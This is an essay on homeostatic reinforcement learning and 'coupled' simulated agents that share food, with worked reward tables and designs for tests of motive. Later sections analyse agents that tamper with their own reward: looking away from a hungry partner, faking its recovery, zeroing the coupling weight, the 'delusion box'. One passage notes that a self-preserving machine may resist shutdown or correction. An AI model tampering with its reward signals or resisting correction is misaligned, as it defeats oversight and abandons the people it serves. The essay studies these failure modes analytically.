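Most machines pursue goals set by people, who also keep them charged and repaired. The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent should also have its own goal of preserving itself, as living things do through homeostasis. A robot with this goal would have to be able to deteriorate and to monitor its own condition. They suggest building it from soft materials with embedded sensors, so that it could detect and repair a cut in its "skin". In a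 phrase that Nerdist quotes, they begin by "paradoxically, introducing vulnerability". The robot might behave better just by "acting as if" it had feelings, and they don't insist that it would have experiences like ours.

A robot that looks after itself could harm people in the process. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio admit that stories about robots often end badly for the humans. They propose two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". If a robot can already feel, they say, "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others" would make it ethical and sociable.

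Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, make the case more urgently in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They complain that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and simulating suitable responses. They think a machine that recognises people's emotions well but isn't affected by them would behave like a sociopath. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio tells Crable that an empathic machine must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

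This proposal combines vulnerability with a link to others. Vulnerability alone gives a machine a reason to look after itself, but not anyone else. Human sociopaths are as vulnerable as the rest of us, and Crable notes that they at least fear for themselves. So the kindness has to come from the link. Vulnerability might still help a machine recognise when others are in trouble, because it could use its own needs as a guide to theirs.

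### Reward as a fall in drive

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the link in simulated agents that learn by **reinforcement learning**. In this method a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Programmers usually give the reward for success at some outside task, such as winning a game. In **homeostatic reinforcement learning**, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2011, the reward depends on the agent's internal state. It is proportional to the fall in drive from one step to the next:

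reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

β is a positive constant that sets the scale. If the drive rises, the reward is negative.

In one of Yoshida and Man's tasks, an agent's energy has a set point of 0, and its drive is the square of its energy level. A meal adds 0.1, each step uses up 0.003, and β is 100. The paper doesn't work out what a meal is worth to such an agent, but the answer follows from these numbers:

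| Energy before the meal | Energy after it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.300 (hungry) | −0.203 | 4.88 |
| −0.050 (slightly hungry) | 0.047 | 0.03 |
| 0 (satisfied) | 0.097 | −0.94 |

The same meal brings a large reward to a hungry agent, next to nothing to one that is only slightly hungry, and a penalty to one that has had enough. Nobody has to program in a rule about when to eat. Nor can the agent profit by starving itself in order to enjoy its dinner, since the reward for eating only pays back what it lost while its energy was falling. (The agents count later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones, which makes it better to eat sooner.)

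Homeostatic coupling changes what counts as the agent's drive:

drive = own drive + *w* × partner's drive

Putting this drive into the reward formula splits the reward into two parts, β times the fall in the agent's own drive and *w*β times the fall in its partner's. Yoshida and Man set the coupling weight *w* to 0.5 in all their experiments, so the agent gets half as much reward for relieving its partner as for relieving itself by the same amount. The partner's hunger only changes the number from which the program calculates reward, and doesn't use up any of the agent's own energy.

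### Sharing food through a mesh

De Waal found that capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man modelled this with about the simplest simulation that could include sharing. One agent, the Possessor, has the food, and the other, the Partner, can't do anything. Each has an energy level of High or Low. At each step the Possessor either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes the food, which makes the Partner's High. An agent that is High and gets no food has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low, and it stays Low until it is fed. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and the simulation restarts.

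A Possessor concerned only with its own energy should always eat, since passing exposes it to a drop and gains it nothing. Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor:

| Their name for the condition | Does it observe the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count in its own? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

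They trained each kind 20 times and measured how long both agents lasted, up to 2,000 steps. Without coupling, Possessors rarely passed food and their episodes stayed short, whether or not they could observe the Partner. An unfed Partner lasts ten steps if it starts Low and about 20 on average if it starts High. With coupling, Possessors learned to share, and both agents survived for long periods.

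Unsurprisingly, observation alone made no difference. The uncoupled Possessor had no use for information about the Partner, because its reward never depended on how the Partner was doing. The experiment doesn't rule out that observation alone could lead to help in a machine with other goals, or in a world where a healthy partner is useful.

Observation did change *how* the coupled Possessors helped. Those that could observe the Partner were more likely to pass food when it was Low. Those that couldn't observe it passed food very often and kept it supplied with more than it needed. The Partner's drive had affected their reward during training, but once trained, they observed only their own energy in this task and couldn't detect whether the Partner was hungry. "Affective empathy" is a slightly misleading name for this, because it suggests that the machine is disturbed by another's distress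 as it happens.

### One step of the calculation

We can use the drive function to calculate when a coupled agent should share. Yoshida and Man set each agent's drive at −ln 0.95 (0.051) when the agent is High and −ln 0.05 (2.996) when it is Low. The other figures here are not in their paper but follow from its rules if we look only one step ahead.

Suppose the Possessor is High, the Partner is Low, and *w* is 0.5:

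- If the Possessor eats, it is certain to be High, with a drive of 0.051. The Partner remains Low, which adds 0.5 × 2.996. The total is 1.549.
- If it passes the food, it has a 90 per cent chance of staying High and a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low, so its expected drive is 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 0.346. The Partner becomes High, which adds 0.5 × 0.051. The total is 0.371.

Passing leaves the drive lower than eating does, so it earns more reward. The drive before either action was also 1.549, so with β set to 1, passing earns about 1.18 on average and eating earns nothing. Without coupling, eating would still earn nothing, but passing would lose 0.29.

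The same calculation for all four combinations gives this table:

| Possessor | Partner | Drive after eating | Drive after passing | Passing is better if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 1.549 | 0.371 | 0.1 |
| High | High | 0.224 | 0.371 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 1.549 | 3.021 | 1 |
| Low | High | 0.224 | 3.021 | 10 |

In every row, the agent should pass the food if *w* times the Partner's gain is greater than its own loss. In the first row, it accepts a one-in-ten risk of going hungry to end the Partner's certain hunger, so any *w* above 0.1 is enough. When both are hungry, its loss equals the Partner's gain, so it feeds itself first unless it gives the Partner's drive more weight than its own.

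At the weight Yoshida and Man chose, the Possessor gives only when it has about enough itself. The Partner would starve without this help, but these agents never had to give up much to share. Batson's participants made a much greater sacrifice when they agreed to take electric shocks.

The calculation also explains the overfeeding. A Possessor that is High but can't observe the Partner should pass the food whenever the chance that the Partner is Low exceeds about 11 per cent. That chance is 10 per cent one step after a feeding wears off and 19 per cent after two, so by the second step the Possessor should feed a Partner that is probably not Low. The trained agents look further than one step ahead, which may shift the threshold somewhat.

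### Carrying food and rescuing the injured

In the second environment, sharing takes planning. The Partner is stuck at the left end of a row of five positions, and the food is at the right end. The Possessor has to pick up food, carry it along the row and hand it over. Energy now varies continuously, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1 or rises above 1, so overfeeding the Partner can also end it.

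Again, only coupled Possessors learned to help. Coupled Possessors that couldn't observe the Partner fed it regardless of its energy level, so the Partner's drive varied a great deal.

Carrying food to the Partner, handing it over, walking back and picking up more takes ten steps, while one meal covers an agent's energy use for about 33. A Possessor therefore has plenty of time to feed both of them. The results show that coupling can produce a sequence of helpful actions, but they are little evidence of what would happen if there were too little food or time for both agents.

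In the third environment, both agents can move around a two-dimensional field and collect, eat and share food. At each step, each agent has a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7. An agent whose energy falls below that level can't move, so it will starve unless the other feeds it. The stranded agent loses 0.001 energy per step, which gives a rescuer about 300 steps to reach it. Yoshida and Man show one rescue in detail, in which one agent fetches a food pellet and takes it to the immobile agent, which can then move again.

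Here an uncoupled agent might have had a selfish reason to help, because it could be the next to have an accident. The two agents also shared a single neural network and learned from each other's experience. But uncoupled agents didn't learn to rescue each other, apparently because the later benefit was too remote or too uncertain to teach them to help.

The field is also the only one of the three worlds in which the agents are clearly vulnerable in Yoshida and Man's sense, meaning that being in poor condition makes an agent less able to improve its condition. In the other two worlds, a hungry Possessor can eat or fetch food as well as a satisfied one until the episode ends. Coupled agents helped in all three worlds, and uncoupled agents helped in none, including the one where they were most vulnerable. So the coupling explains the help, and vulnerability doesn't seem to have been needed.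 In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, an earlier version of the work, Yoshida and Man (2024) similarly concluded that agents need some motivation beyond their own homeostasis to help.

### Reading hunger from an expression

In the earlier experiments, the simulation gave coupled agents the Partner's true energy level. Real animals and robots have to judge it from outward signs. In their last experiment, Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network produced from the agent's energy level. Both agents had the same network, as members of a species might show hunger in the same way.

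The Possessor could observe its own expression and its own energy, so it could learn a decoder that inferred energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate how hungry the Partner was. The coupling used this estimate in place of the Partner's true energy.

The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the row of five positions, averaged over 20 runs, with a 95 per cent interval. Some Possessors observed the Partner's expression directly, and others observed the energy level the decoder estimated from it. For comparison, Yoshida and Man left some decoders untrained, so their estimates were more or less arbitrary.

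| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes the decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled, no observation | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled, observes the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, observes the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would reach the limit after about 333 steps. The 356 steps with uncoupled Possessors are therefore roughly what we would expect if they never fed the Partner.

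With a trained decoder, coupling increased survival at least sixfold. Adding observation probably increased survival further, which would fit the food-sharing results, but the intervals for the coupled agents overlap.

The right-hand column is harder to explain. Coupled Possessors with untrained decoders misjudged the Partner's hunger, yet still kept it alive much longer than uncoupled ones did. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and suspect it is related to energy being continuous here, since it didn't happen in the food-sharing task. Perhaps even an untrained decoder turns different expressions into different numbers. If its number happened to move towards zero when the Partner ate, the Possessor would get a reward for feeding it. The very wide intervals fit this guess, since only some untrained decoders would produce that reward.

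The trained decoder works because the two agents express hunger identically. A soft robot that had learned what its own low battery looks like would not know from that what a hungry child looks like. For a machine's vulnerability to help it recognise ours, its needs and its ways of showing them would have to closely resemble ours, or it would have to learn about us in some other way. The Partner also can't fake its expression. An agent that could look hungry at will might get a coupled machine to keep feeding it.

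### A controller that plans ahead

Aishik Sanyal, an independent research engineer, built a smaller system that is easier to analyze. The agent in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) doesn't learn. It simulates the results of possible actions and chooses those that lead to the best predicted state for itself. Its distress is how far its energy falls below its set point, plus its estimate of the Partner's shortfall multiplied by the coupling weight, λ. From this, the program calculates several quantities, including how good the agent's state is and how aroused the agent is, and combines them into a score.

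Sanyal's agent includes the Partner's present need in its simulation each time it chooses an action. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents were rewarded in training for the Partner's recovery, and some then acted without any information about the Partner's condition. This difference bears on whether the help is genuine concern.

Sanyal also removed a possible hidden incentive by letting the helper carry on whether or not the Partner dies. Yoshida and Man end an episode when either agent fails, so a Possessor might keep the Partner alive to earn more reward itself. This incentive can't have been strong, because uncoupled Possessors let the Partner starve under the same rule. An agent that keeps its drive steady earns almost no reward at each step, so it loses little when the episode ends. But the rule might still have added to the effect of coupling.

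In Sanyal's first task, the agent has one item of food and can eat it, pass it to the Partner or do nothing. The agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and the Partner with 0.20. Because the task has only one step, Sanyal could calculate exactly how the choice depends on λ. The agent eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it if λ is above that. At the 0.95 he used for his tests, the agent passes the food and ends with 0.54, while the Partner ends with 0.44. Without coupling, the agent would have eaten the food and ended with 0.79, and the Partner would have ended with 0.19.

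The same reasoning explains both the threshold of 0.91 in Sanyal's task and the much lower 0.1 in Yoshida and Man's. When Sanyal's agent passes the food, it gives up 0.25 of energy and the Partner gains 0.25. This is close to the case in which both of Yoshida and Man's agents are Low, where the agent's loss equals the Partner's gain and the threshold is 1. How strongly a machine must be coupled before it helps depends mainly on how much it loses by helping compared with how much the other agent benefits.

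Sanyal's figures also show that, at 0.95, the agent passes rather than eats because passing leaves it less aroused. The measure of how good its own state is still slightly favours eating, even with the Partner's distress included.

The second task is a corridor with food at the left end, the Partner at the right end and a hazard in the middle. The agent starts in the middle and plans up to ten steps ahead in an 18-step episode. Without coupling, it walks left, eats the food and then idles while the Partner declines. With coupling, it carries the food the length of the corridor and hands it over at step 9. The agent then ends with an energy of 0.605, compared with 0.745 when it ate the food, and the Partner ends with 0.27 instead of 0.02. Sanyal counts this as a rescue because the Partner's energy rises above its starting level, though the Partner is still far from well fed.

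### Cutting the connection

An experimenter can remove one part of a simulated agent and leave everything else alone, which nobody could do to the rats on midazolam. Sanyal made three changes, which he calls lesions by analogy with brain damage. The first, a sham lesion, left the coupling working, and the agent kept helping. The second switched the coupling off, and the agent stopped helping. The third left the coupling on but gave it an incorrect value for the Partner's energy, and the agent again stopped helping.

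The last of the three is the most informative. Switching off the coupling removes the only way the Partner can affect the agent's choice, so the agent was bound to stop helping. (Sanyal admits the same about his agents that could observe the Partner without being coupled to it.) But the agent with incorrect information still had all its machinery for responding to a Partner. It stopped helping because the signal no longer matched the Partner's condition, so in this controller some extra disturbance alone isn't enough to make the agent help. Yoshida and Man's untrained decoders, by contrast, gave poor information and still led to some help. Perhaps their agents learned to make some use of a poor signal, which Sanyal's agent couldn't do.

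Sanyal ran each condition with 64 random seeds and got identical results every time, because nothing in the tasks depends on chance. The repeated runs therefore add no evidence about other settings.

In the corridor, Sanyal tried five values of λ from 0 to 1 at three levels of metabolic load, which changed how much energy the agents used and how much they gained from food. Under low load, the agent helped at every value from 0.25 up, though its own losses rose sharply at λ = 1. Under medium and high load, it didn't help at any value.

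So strong coupling doesn't guarantee help. Sanyal attributes the failure to metabolic demand and the time available. The agent acts only for results it can foresee. It could plan ten steps ahead, and even under low load the rescue came at step 9. If its simulations never show the Partner recovering, it has no reason to start helping, however much the Partner's distress adds to its own. People sometimes give up in the same way on troubles they feel keenly but can't see how to relieve.

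A designer who wanted a dependable helper would therefore have to consider foresight and resources as well as the coupling weight. In both studies, the researchers chose that weight by hand. None of the agents developed a coupling on its own or learned how strong one should be.

### Active partners and mortal machines

Except in the two-dimensional field, the partners in these experiments could only wait to be fed. They couldn't refuse food, return a favour or take advantage of the helper. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) studies two agents that both act. They interact for 100 rounds, and each has a weight that sets how far it takes the other into account. With one agent's weight fixed at 0.5 or 0.7, the rate of mutual cooperation was about one half when the other's weight was 0.20, and it rose rapidly at higher weights. Near 0.20,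 the agents also switched most between cooperating and not cooperating within a run. A designer who set the weight only just high enough might therefore get an erratic helper. The model isn't homeostatic, but its results suggest that thresholds like those for sharing food also appear between agents that can respond to each other.

The people who first proposed vulnerable machines have since argued that a machine might come to look after others without anybody coupling it to them (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*). They call a machine *mortal* if it can enter states from which it will never recover or be reset. (Yoshida and Man's agents would not qualify, because they start afresh after each failure.) To avoid such states for as long as possible, a mortal machine should keep many options open. Other agents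 can widen or narrow its options, so over a long enough period it should find that protecting those agents is useful to itself.

They cite Yoshida and Man, but the experiments give this argument little support. The agents did not help when they had only themselves to maintain, even in the field, where each might one day need the other. They helped once the programmers had added the other's drive to their own. Agents in a richer world, with longer lives and more to offer each other, might discover that helping is useful, but nobody has shown this with homeostatic agents.

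Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe a simulation of an agent and its pet. The agent tries to make its series of actions and states as varied as possible, and it gives up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet move about more. The designers gave it no instruction to benefit the pet, but it does so when the pet's states are included among those it represents, presumably because a pet that can roam adds to the variety. The designers had again made the other's condition part of what the agent was maximising, though less openly than by writing *w* into a formula.

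A machine that works to keep itself going may also resist people who want to switch it off or correct it. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but think that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. Coupling alone wouldn't remove the risk. An agent that gives its partner's drive a weight of 0.5 counts its own drive twice as heavily, so if both are equally hungry and there is only one meal, the agent will take it for itself.

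## Testing whether a coupled machine seeks relief or the other's good

Yoshida and Man's coupled agents share food because of one line of arithmetic:

drive = own drive + *w* × partner's drive

The weighted sum could measure one agent's discomfort, in which case the partner's hunger bothers the agent, and the agent feeds the partner to stop that. Or it could measure how badly both agents are doing, with the partner counting for half as much (*w* was 0.5). An aunt who gave her nephew's interests half the weight of her own would do the same calculation, and we wouldn't say she was merely trying to calm herself down.

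Both readings give the same number whatever state the two agents are in, so working out the drive can't show which is right.

### A welfare term inside brackets

Sanyal says that his controller contains no reward for the partner's welfare. He contrasts the score it uses with one that it doesn't:

score with a welfare term = score for the agent's own state + β × partner's welfare

His planner adds up four quantities, all about the agent itself: how good its state is, how aroused it is, how strongly its current state persists, and its "body-budget error". The partner affects an earlier step, when the program calculates how distressed the agent is.

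This accurately describes how Sanyal laid out the program, but it is a less accurate description of what the program computes. The body-budget error is just the coupled distress, and the planner multiplies it by −0.4. If we multiply out the brackets, we get

−0.4 × (own shortfall + λ × partner's shortfall) = −0.4 × own shortfall − 0.4λ × partner's shortfall

The last term is a partner-welfare term, with a β of 0.38 at the λ of 0.95 that Sanyal used. The first two quantities also depend on the coupled distress, in more complicated ways. The agent makes the same choices with or without the brackets, so it would be odd if its motives depended on them.

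Sanyal argues that the coupling is more than a relabelled bonus for helping. The partner's state disturbs the agent's own regulation before the planner looks ahead, and cutting the coupling ends the helping while leaving the planner unchanged. These lesions show that the help depends on the coupling. But similar lesions would show much the same about an agent with an explicit welfare term, because deleting the β term from its score would also end the helping and leave everything else unchanged.

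The layout would matter, though, if something could come between the partner's condition and the agent's distress.

### Look away and eat

A thermostat with its sensor in the neighbour's flat and one with its sensor on this side of a thin wall behave alike until somebody insulates the wall. The food-sharing task has no equivalent of insulation, because the Possessor can only eat the food or pass it. Suppose we add a third action, LOOK AWAY AND EAT, which lets the Possessor eat while shutting out the Partner for one step. Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal gave an agent this option, so the figures for it below come from an extension of the task, not from their papers.

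As before, the Possessor's energy is High, the Partner's is Low, *w* is 0.5 and we look one step ahead. While the Possessor looks away, it receives no signal from the Partner, so the Partner adds nothing to the drive the Possessor registers.

Consider two hypothetical planners that use the same formula. A *gauge planner* predicts its own drive reading after each action and picks the action with the lowest reading. A *world planner* predicts each agent's actual condition after each action, puts both conditions into the formula with its present *w*, and picks the action with the lowest total, whether or not it will ever register that total.

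| Action | Partner afterwards | Gauge planner's score | World planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | Low | 1.549 | 1.549 |
| Pass | High | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| Look away and eat | Low | 0.051 | 1.549 |

Lower scores are better. The gauge planner looks away because it predicts that it will then register only its own drive, 0.051. The world planner adds 0.5 × 2.996 to that score because the Partner will be just as hungry unobserved. This raises the score for looking away to 1.549, so the world planner passes the food instead.

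Whether the agent is seeking relief or showing concern depends on whether it predicts and scores its own future readings or the partner's future condition, not on the equation. The two kinds of planner make the same choices about eating and passing, so an experiment that offers only those two actions can't distinguish them.

Planning further ahead would not stop the gauge planner from looking away, even though the episode ends when the Partner has been Low for ten steps. Each reward is a fall in drive, so the agent's total discounted reward (with β set to 1) equals its starting drive minus a weighted average of all its later drive readings. The lowest possible reading is 0.051, and an agent gets it at every step by looking away and eating. Even a well-fed Partner in full view would add 0.026 to the reading. By the time the Partner starves and the simulation stops, the gauge planner's drive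 is no longer falling, so it has no further reward to lose.

Sanyal's figures suggest a similar result. With coupling, his agent scores passing only 0.077 higher than eating, while without coupling it scores eating 0.4 higher than passing. If the agent could switch the coupling off for the length of a meal by looking away, doing so would therefore beat passing by at least 0.4, assuming that the partner's distress can only lower the agent's score. His planner would predict this benefit if its simulations drop the partner's estimated energy from the calculation while the agent isn't looking, but not if the estimate goes on falling. None of his tasks depends on which of these the simulations do.

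The gauge planner's choice also depends on how well looking away works. Suppose the agent remembers the Partner after looking away, and the memory preserves some fraction of the Partner's contribution. Looking away then scores 0.051 plus that fraction of 1.498, which is worse than passing if the fraction exceeds about 21 per cent. A relief-seeking machine with a good memory would therefore feed its partner. Hoffman and Hornstein suspected that the people who helped Elaine did so for the same reason.

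A world planner would give something up to see the Partner, whereas a gauge planner would give something up to avoid seeing it. Two steps after the Partner was last fed, it has a 19 per cent chance of being Low. If the world planner can't see the Partner, its best choice is to pass the food anyway. If it can, it passes the food only when the Partner needs it, which lowers the expected total by a further 0.119. Batson's concerned participants often chose to hear from a young woman again even when the news was likely to be bad, so they behaved more like the world planner.

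Any agent that compares options has to do so internally, so an egoist can't dismiss the world planner's concern just because it, too, is lowering a number in its own program. What matters is what would lower that number. If the Partner stays hungry, only an improvement in the planner's own condition would.

### Agents that tamper with their own reward

Looking away is a mild form of what computer scientists call **reward tampering**. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can tamper with the function that turns information into reward, as a coupled agent would by setting its own *w* to zero, or with the information that the function receives, as it would by looking away.

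Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered the extreme case of ideal agents with a "delusion box", a program between the agent and the world that the agent can set to alter whatever it observes. An agent that maximises reward will set the box to show the highest reward for ever. It will do this, at the latest, once it believes the probability that it has such a box is above 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects without one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

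Two of their other agents also use the box. One pursues a goal defined by what it observes, so it fakes the observations. Another gets its reward for predicting correctly, so it makes its observations predictable. The remaining kind of agent seeks knowledge, and the best agent of that kind leaves the box alone most of the time because it can learn little from its own fabrications. Ring and Orseau conclude that the other agents are not inherently interested in their environment, "but only in some inner value". The same is true of the gauge planner. The world planner doesn't seek knowledge, but it has a similar reason to leave the box alone, since no setting of the box will feed the Partner.

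They also considered a world that can alter the agent's program. In a simple case, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to survive, because the box already gives it all the reward it can get. The gauge planner ends up in much the same position, because once it has shut out its partner, its drive depends only on its own hunger.

Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy for each kind of tampering. In the first, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, the agent judges simulated futures by its current reward function. It gains nothing by planning to set *w* to zero, because it judges a future with a starving partner by its present *w*. In the second, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, the agent's reward is calculated from what it believes about the world, not directly from what it observes. An agent that has just looked away from a hungry partner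 still believes the partner is hungry.

The world planner combines both remedies. It can assess the partner's real condition only through its own beliefs, so errors in those beliefs can misdirect its concern.

### Sympathy as a reward

Steven Byrnes, who approaches AI safety through neuroscience, describes human sympathy in similar terms. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces a "Sympathy Reward", which makes people feel pleasure when a friend or idol seems happy and displeasure when one seems to be suffering. He warns against taking the name too literally, since the same reward motivates people both to relieve suffering and to ignore it, most simply by looking away and thinking about something else.

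Looking away doesn't always bring relief. Byrnes gives the example of a person who has just seen a big spider. If the displeasure came only from having the spider in view, he could close his eyes and feel better. Byrnes thinks that in people, another process learns which situations go with spiders and triggers displeasure at the mere belief that one is near. Likewise, people can feel sympathy for friends who are far away. This is close to Hibbard's remedy, except that evolution would already have produced it in people.

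Byrnes lists five ways sympathy can fail to arise, and he thinks people use all of them to spare themselves. Each has a counterpart in a coupled machine, though Byrnes did not propose the counterparts in the table.

| How a person avoids sympathy | What a coupled machine might do |
|---|---|
| Pays no attention to the sufferer | Look away |
| Doesn't see the sufferer as a person | Classify the partner as an object, with no drive to count |
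| Sees the sufferer as an enemy | Make *w* negative |
| Sees the sufferer as unimportant | Lower *w* |
| Decides that the sufferer is doing well | Accept a false estimate of the partner's energy |

Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people like to think of themselves as compassionate because others admire it, that anxiety draws their attention back, and that love and an interest in other people play a part. If he is right, human sympathy works as well as it does because several other motives keep people's attention on the sufferer, and engineers who copied only the coupling would leave those motives out.

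The neuron groups in Byrnes's theory are hypothetical, so the theory is a well-developed guess about the brain. But it shows how sympathy could work by reward without everyone being a relief-seeker. For Byrnes, a desire forms when a concept is active just before a reward and so comes to seem good as an end in itself. The desire lasts only as long as the concept keeps predicting reward. This is nearly Garson's reinforcement hedonism. A man could want his friend to be well for the friend's own sake and still be tempted not to pick up the phone on a bad evening.

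### What a trained agent has learned

The gauge planner and the world planner are easy to tell apart because we know what they calculate. Yoshida and Man's agents are harder to classify, since they learned from reward and nobody specified what they should predict.

In the food-sharing task, the Possessor's neural network learned with two actions, EAT and PASS. In every situation that came up, feeding the Partner also lowered the Partner's contribution to the drive, so the reward couldn't favour a network that had learned one aim over a network that had learned the other. Similarly, a dog that gets excited when its owner puts on his coat and takes down the lead could be responding to the coat or the lead. We can't tell which until he puts on his coat without taking down the lead.

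If somebody added a look-away action to a trained network, the network's initial behavior would depend on accidents such as its starting weights and how the programmer connected the new action. After further training, its behavior would depend on how the program calculated the reward. In most of Yoshida and Man's experiments, the simulation used the Partner's true energy to calculate the reward, even when the Possessor couldn't observe it. Looking away would then bring no more reward than eating, so training wouldn't favor it. In the runs with expressions, the drive came from the Partner's displayed state. If looking away replaced the display with a blank, and the decoder read the blank as an energy near the set point, an agent could learn to look away.

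In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes disputes Beren Millidge's 2023 argument that empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards, and so needn't have evolved for its social benefits. Millidge reasons that a brain that has learned that its own pain is bad will tend to treat someone else's as bad too. Byrnes replies that the two situations aren't very alike, and that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. In *Social drives 1*, he adds that if the reward doesn't depend on a resemblance, the resemblance helps only until the learner notices the difference. Similarly, a network that happened to start out treating an unseen partner like a visible one might stop doing so if its reward depended only on what it could see.

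### Four tests

Batson and his critics had to infer people's aims from what they did when an experimenter changed their options. The same designs would work on a machine, and in some ways work better, because an experimenter can give a machine an escape that really ends its distress and can run the same agent through every condition. The table lists predictions for the two planners in four such tests, using the food-sharing task with the Possessor High and the Partner Low.

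| Test | Gauge planner | World planner |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Passes (0.371 against 1.549 for eating) | Passes |
| Easy escape: it can look away | Looks away and eats (0.051) | Passes |
| Substitute relief: 2 comes off every reading, down to a minimum of 0 | Eats (0 against 0.102 for passing) | Passes |
| Clamped variable: its drive will read 1.549 whatever it does | Has no preference | Passes |
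| False recovery: it can make a Low Partner look High | Fakes the recovery and eats (0.077) | Passes |

The world planner scores passing at 0.371 and every alternative at 1.549 in all five rows, because none of the changes makes the Partner less hungry.

A test with an easy escape must also give the agent a way to help the Partner. Otherwise, the world planner would score looking and not looking the same, and an experimenter would learn nothing from seeing the agent turn away. An agent that stays and helps could still be seeking relief, if it would remember the Partner's distress after looking away. It might also stay because it never learned what looking away does, so it needs to practice that action before the test.

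**Substitute relief** is the machine version of promising people that they will soon feel better. Offering the agent a treat, such as warmth, wouldn't work when its drive is a plain sum. The treat would lower the totals for eating and passing by the same amount, so a relief-seeker would still pass the food. Cialdini's prediction holds only if one relief makes another less valuable. In the table this happens because the reading can't go below zero. With the substitute, eating would leave the agent at 0, while passing would leave a one-in-ten chance that the agent itself drops to Low, which the substitute couldn't fully offset.

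An agent could pass this test and still have an interest in relief. A planner could score its own readings and the partner's real condition together, and people may well do something similar. Such a planner would pass if its concern alone were enough to outweigh the small risk to itself, so passing would show that it had some concern but not how much.

The **clamped variable** corresponds to the pill that supposedly froze people's moods. The experimenter has to fix the agent's registered drive without changing its information about the Partner, because an agent with no information that the Partner is hungry may stop helping whatever its motive. The agent also needs information about the clamp, or it will keep acting as though it could still get relief.

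This test isn't useful for some existing machines. In Sanyal's controller, the partner's condition affects the choice only through coupled distress, so clamping that distress would stop the help by construction. Yoshida and Man's trained agents receive energy levels as input, but not the combined drive. The program calculates that drive separately to determine the reward. Clamping it after training therefore wouldn't change the agents' behavior, and their continued help wouldn't be evidence of concern.

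**False recovery** most closely resembles a case from Everitt and colleagues, who simulated a small world where an agent gets a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, which they compare to taping little pictures to its camera lens. A coupled agent might similarly be able to change a hungry partner's expression to a contented one.

The test works only if the agent has learned that a partner's display can be wrong, for example by watching partners who looked well collapse a few steps later. Otherwise, an agent that cares about its partner could be fooled by a false display, just as a mother who cares about her son may believe him when he says he's fine. An agent that has learned this and still chooses to fake its partner's recovery might be seeking relief, or it might have come to want contented expressions for their own sake.

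Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal ran any of these tests. Sanyal came closest with two lesions, switching off the coupling in one and feeding it a wrong value for the partner's energy in the other. But the agent had no chance to choose these changes. A world planner whose only information about the partner was the wrong value could stop helping, just as a gauge planner would.

The tests would take little compute. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents had a hidden layer of 16 units and trained for 25,000 steps, which is tiny by current standards.

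### Three views of coupled machines

The view that coupling is self-interest describes the gauge planner well but the world planner poorly. Its supporters can point out that the agent helps its partner only because of its own drive, and that the help would stop if the partner no longer affected that drive. The gauge planner would let its partner starve as soon as it found a way to avoid detecting it. The world planner could get a reading of 0.051 by looking away, but it feeds its partner even though its expected reading is then 0.371, which is worse for its own drive.

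The opposite view is that caring consists in coupling, so that to care about somebody is nothing more than for their condition to count in one's decisions. Yoshida and Man seem to lean this way when they say their agents needed an internalised motivation for others' well-being. Batson's own account of motives as forces towards removing a discrepancy makes the view more attractive than it may sound. If the valued state is that the partner is fed, a world planner's interest in it is about as direct as such a simple agent's could be.

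But the view needs two qualifications. First, the machine has to be coupled to its partner's condition and not to a signal of it, or the gauge planner would count as caring too. Second, reducing the partner's drive doesn't always do the partner good. A machine that could move its partner's set point could make the partner content to starve. Byrnes sees the same fault in human sympathy. He thinks it gives us some motivation to slip magical antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks against their wishes, though other motives usually stop us. Anybody who did that would be changing the sufferer's feelings, but we might still doubt that he was acting for the sufferer's good.

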